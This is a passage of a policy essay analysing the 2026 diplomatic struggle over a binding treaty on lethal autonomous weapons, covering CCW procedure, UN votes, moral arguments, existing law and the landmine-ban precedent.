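The two main opponents, Russia and the United States, behaved differently. Diplomats accused the Russian delegation of stalling in bad faith but said the Americans were looking for a statement everyone could accept, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which summarises reporting by The Guardian. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings. Russia had used a similar tactic in November 2024, when it would confirm the rules only if the meeting restricted observers' participation (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The Americans had also proposed a slow timetable, with five years to agree a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that governments can agree a whole treaty in 15 months.

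The procedural dispute did further damage that got less attention. A review conference is supposed to review how well the parties are carrying out existing rules, but Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said this one never did, even though conflicts and civilian casualties are increasing (Anews).

Opposition extended beyond Russia and the United States, the governments campaigners mostly blame. The Guardian lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the governments that preferred a non-binding agreement. Germany's position is surprising because its new governing coalition had promised in 2021 to work for a binding international ban. The Guardian also lists China, Iran and Ukraine among those that supported a new protocol or were ready to support one.

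The consensus rule makes such support hard to interpret. A government that expects Russia or the United States to block a treaty can endorse one without much risk of having to obey it. In 2021, China wanted to ban only the use of autonomous weapons, which would have left it free to develop them. Governments that oppose a treaty can also say little and let Russia take the blame. So the Geneva count may include some insincere supporters, and the short list of blockers probably leaves out some governments that were glad of the result.

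### What a large majority can do

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block it, but its resolutions do not bind anyone. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling on states to negotiate an instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says 163 states supported it.

That majority is no larger than before. The committee's first resolution on these weapons, in 2023, received 164 votes in favour and 5 against, with 8 abstentions (United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). Support fell to 156 in November 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But keeping about the same majority is some progress, because the resolutions have become more demanding. The December 2024 resolution arranged a meeting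 in New York. In the 2025 resolution, states asked the Geneva experts to finish their draft with a view to future negotiations, and in the 2026 resolution they asked for the negotiations themselves.

Counts of support also depend on the question. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed 40 countries that wanted new law to ban and restrict autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch reported in *UN* (2025) that by May 2025 more than 120 supported negotiating a treaty. About 100 backed binding rules in Geneva 18 months later, although nobody has reported that 20 governments changed their minds. It is easier for governments to support calls for a treaty than to insist on one in talks with the United States and Russia.

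The best evidence that the majority can grow comes from the experts' session in March 2026. At the start of the week, just over 40 states were willing to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By the end, a group of African states had joined them, bringing the total to more than 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them. But a state that neither makes nor plans to buy autonomous weapons gives up little by agreeing to a ban, so these were probably the easiest governments to win over. Terman and Voeten's results also suggest that the United States would listen more to Britain or Japan, which both preferred a non-binding text, than to a larger number of states with which it has weaker ties.

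Votes against a resolution can also mislead. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain and France among the nine. The resolution went further than Biden's nuclear statement with Xi a year earlier, because it covered whole command systems and included the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons. Biden had also left office by then. The vote is not evidence that Trump's government wants software to launch missiles, but it does suggest that a nuclear power may accept a limit it has worded jointly with a rival and refuse a similar one from a majority.

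### The moral case

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, calls machines that can kill without human control "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" (Guterres). He wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, when he leaves office. In August he and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, urged governments to show "political courage" and begin negotiations, as UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls* reports. Pope Leo XIV, whose encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* appeared in May, has also called for binding rules. The pope and humanitarian groups want governments to act before the weapons become too common to regulate easily.

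JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that Guterres and Spoljaric are asking for two prohibitions. The first would cover weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of autonomous weapons probably will not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. The second would cover weapons that target people. An ICRC expert objects that such weapons reduce a human life to data and the operations of a machine. The ICRC would restrict but not ban all other autonomous weapons.

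The two prohibitions rest on different arguments. The argument from unpredictability depends on the state of the technology. It would become much weaker, and might even favour drones, if engineers could show that a drone made fewer mistakes than a frightened 20-year-old soldier. The argument about targeting people would still stand, because its premise is that a machine should not decide to kill a person even if the decision is right. Egypt's delegate took this view in 2023, when she said that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill. However, this argument could rule out a weapon that would have saved civilians, and a government that cares mainly about casualties has no obvious reason to accept it.

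Both arguments include a practical concern about responsibility. If a machine chooses the wrong target, the commander can deny choosing it and the manufacturer can deny firing the weapon. Guterres and Spoljaric warn that this would make it harder to hold anyone responsible for errors and breaches. It would also make compliance harder to secure, because anyone challenging a breach needs to know whom to accuse.

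Guterres and the ICRC are about as impartial as anyone in diplomacy. Neither sells weapons or competes with anyone's army, whereas the Pope is defending his own powers when he objects to how China appoints bishops. Their appeals still did not produce the mandate they wanted. The appeals may have influenced governments with little to lose, though these governments could have reached the same view on their own. The most that can be said of the main developers is that Russia and the United States let the two-year mandate through when either could have vetoed it. One diplomat who favoured new law called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse".

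### Whether existing law is enough

Some delegates in Geneva who opposed a treaty made a serious argument that no new law was necessary. The laws of war already require armies to distinguish civilians from fighters and forbid attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians. These rules apply to every weapon, so a drone that cannot be used within them is already illegal to use. In 2021 the American delegation said a non-binding text would help to clarify what the law requires and promote responsible behaviour (Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*). It suggested a code of conduct, which found few supporters.

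Critics agree that existing law applies. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) says in its opening lines that it does. But critics argue that the law was written for people who make judgements, and that it does not specify how much of that judgement a commander may leave to software. More than 100 states told the November conference that the weapons raise new kinds of problem. Human Rights Watch adds that voluntary rules would do harm by making the weapons respectable and so helping them spread.

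RBC-Ukraine reported in late September that American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours in Geneva amending an earlier draft, and had removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. If existing law already required such a check, the United States would have lost nothing by leaving it in. So American officials presumably think the law does not require one, or do not want to say that it always does. They could have a respectable reason, since the crew of a ship under attack by a dozen missiles has no time to check each one. But a rule could make an exception for missile defence, and the reported change removed the requirement altogether.

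The amendment is compatible with the narrower version of the Shenzhen understanding, which does not require anyone to check individual targets. The American delegation told the Geneva conference that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. Other governments can now quote that statement, though a report that the two leaders had agreed to ensure such control would be more useful.

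The American preference for non-binding rules is a weaker argument against binding law now than it was in 2021, because the United States did not endorse the most recent voluntary text on military AI. It endorsed the first two international statements, at The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a set of principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

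### The landmine treaty

Campaigners have wanted to move negotiations out of the CCW for years, and they usually cite the landmine ban as a precedent. After the CCW restricted anti-personnel mines without banning them, Canada and other willing governments wrote a complete ban outside it and signed it in 1997. They did not need the agreement of the United States, Russia or China, and none of those three has joined. In 2021 both Stern and Anews treated the ban as a success that could be repeated with autonomous weapons, and Anews called the mines practically outlawed worldwide.

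The effect on states that did not join is harder to establish. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, and has used hardly any since the 1991 Gulf War. The treaty cannot have started that restraint, but it may have helped sustain it, since most American allies had joined and would have objected to fighting alongside an army that laid mines. The restraint ended, at least partly, in November 2024, when Biden agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, where Russia has laid enormous numbers of them.

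Five members also left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland. All five border Russia, which had never given up its own mines, and they wanted the option of mining their frontiers against its army. These withdrawals fit Carnegie and Carson's threat mechanism, as the treaty has held least well among the members that felt most threatened. It still binds most of the world's states, many of which have destroyed their stocks.

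A treaty on autonomous weapons similar to the landmine treaty would probably come under more strain. Armies could replace anti-personnel mines with other weapons, though with some drawbacks, whereas several of the strongest armies now see autonomy as a way to win. A mine in a field is also evidence that somebody laid it. Outsiders would have no such evidence of whether a drone had been set to operate autonomously, so campaigners would find it much harder to shame an offender. The landmine treaty started with Britain, France, Germany and Japan among its members. If those governments still oppose binding rules, a treaty on autonomous weapons would start without them.

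### Whether to leave

Supporters of a treaty could go to the General Assembly or hold a conference of their own. Human Rights Watch prefers the Assembly to the CCW because it is open to more countries and decides by majority, so one government cannot block a decision. Moving there would not by itself make governments enthusiastic. Only 96 countries sent officials to the Assembly's first meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2025, although 166 had voted for the resolution that set it up.

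A treaty among willing governments would be worth having even without the great powers, because it would contain a definition of human control that dozens of governments had accepted. A diplomat could then ask the American or Chinese government how its practice differed from that definition, a more precise question than anyone can ask about the Shenzhen understanding. The treaty would also show which supporters had been sincere, because China and Iran would have to sign or explain why not. It would not stop Russia or the United States from using autonomous weapons, and the experience with landmines suggests that some members would leave if a neighbour used them.

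Leaving now would also mean giving up the first mandate that points towards an actual instrument, so there is a good case for using the two years first. Nakamitsu insists that a binding agreement is "still open", and the experts will recommend whether the text should become a protocol. But the supporters need to hold the option of a separate treaty in reserve. If Russia can keep blocking the text without consequence, it has no reason to stop in 2028, and a separate treaty might be a consequence it would like to avoid. In 2023 its delegate objected that the Assembly's resolution was meant to move the discussion elsewhere, and called the Geneva experts "the only and best forum" (UN General Assembly). That could be a sincere opinion about procedure, but Russia would have had little need to say it if it did not mind an outside treaty.

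Repetition has weakened the threat to negotiate elsewhere. Human Rights Watch said in 2021 that countries should look for another route, and five years later the same governments are still negotiating in the same forum. To be believed this time, the supporters would have to prepare now. They could name a host country and a date soon after the mandate ends, and agree on a starting text, most of which the experts' draft already provides. They should also spend the two years trying to win over Germany, Britain and Japan, since the American government would find it easier to ignore a treaty that none of its main allies had joined.
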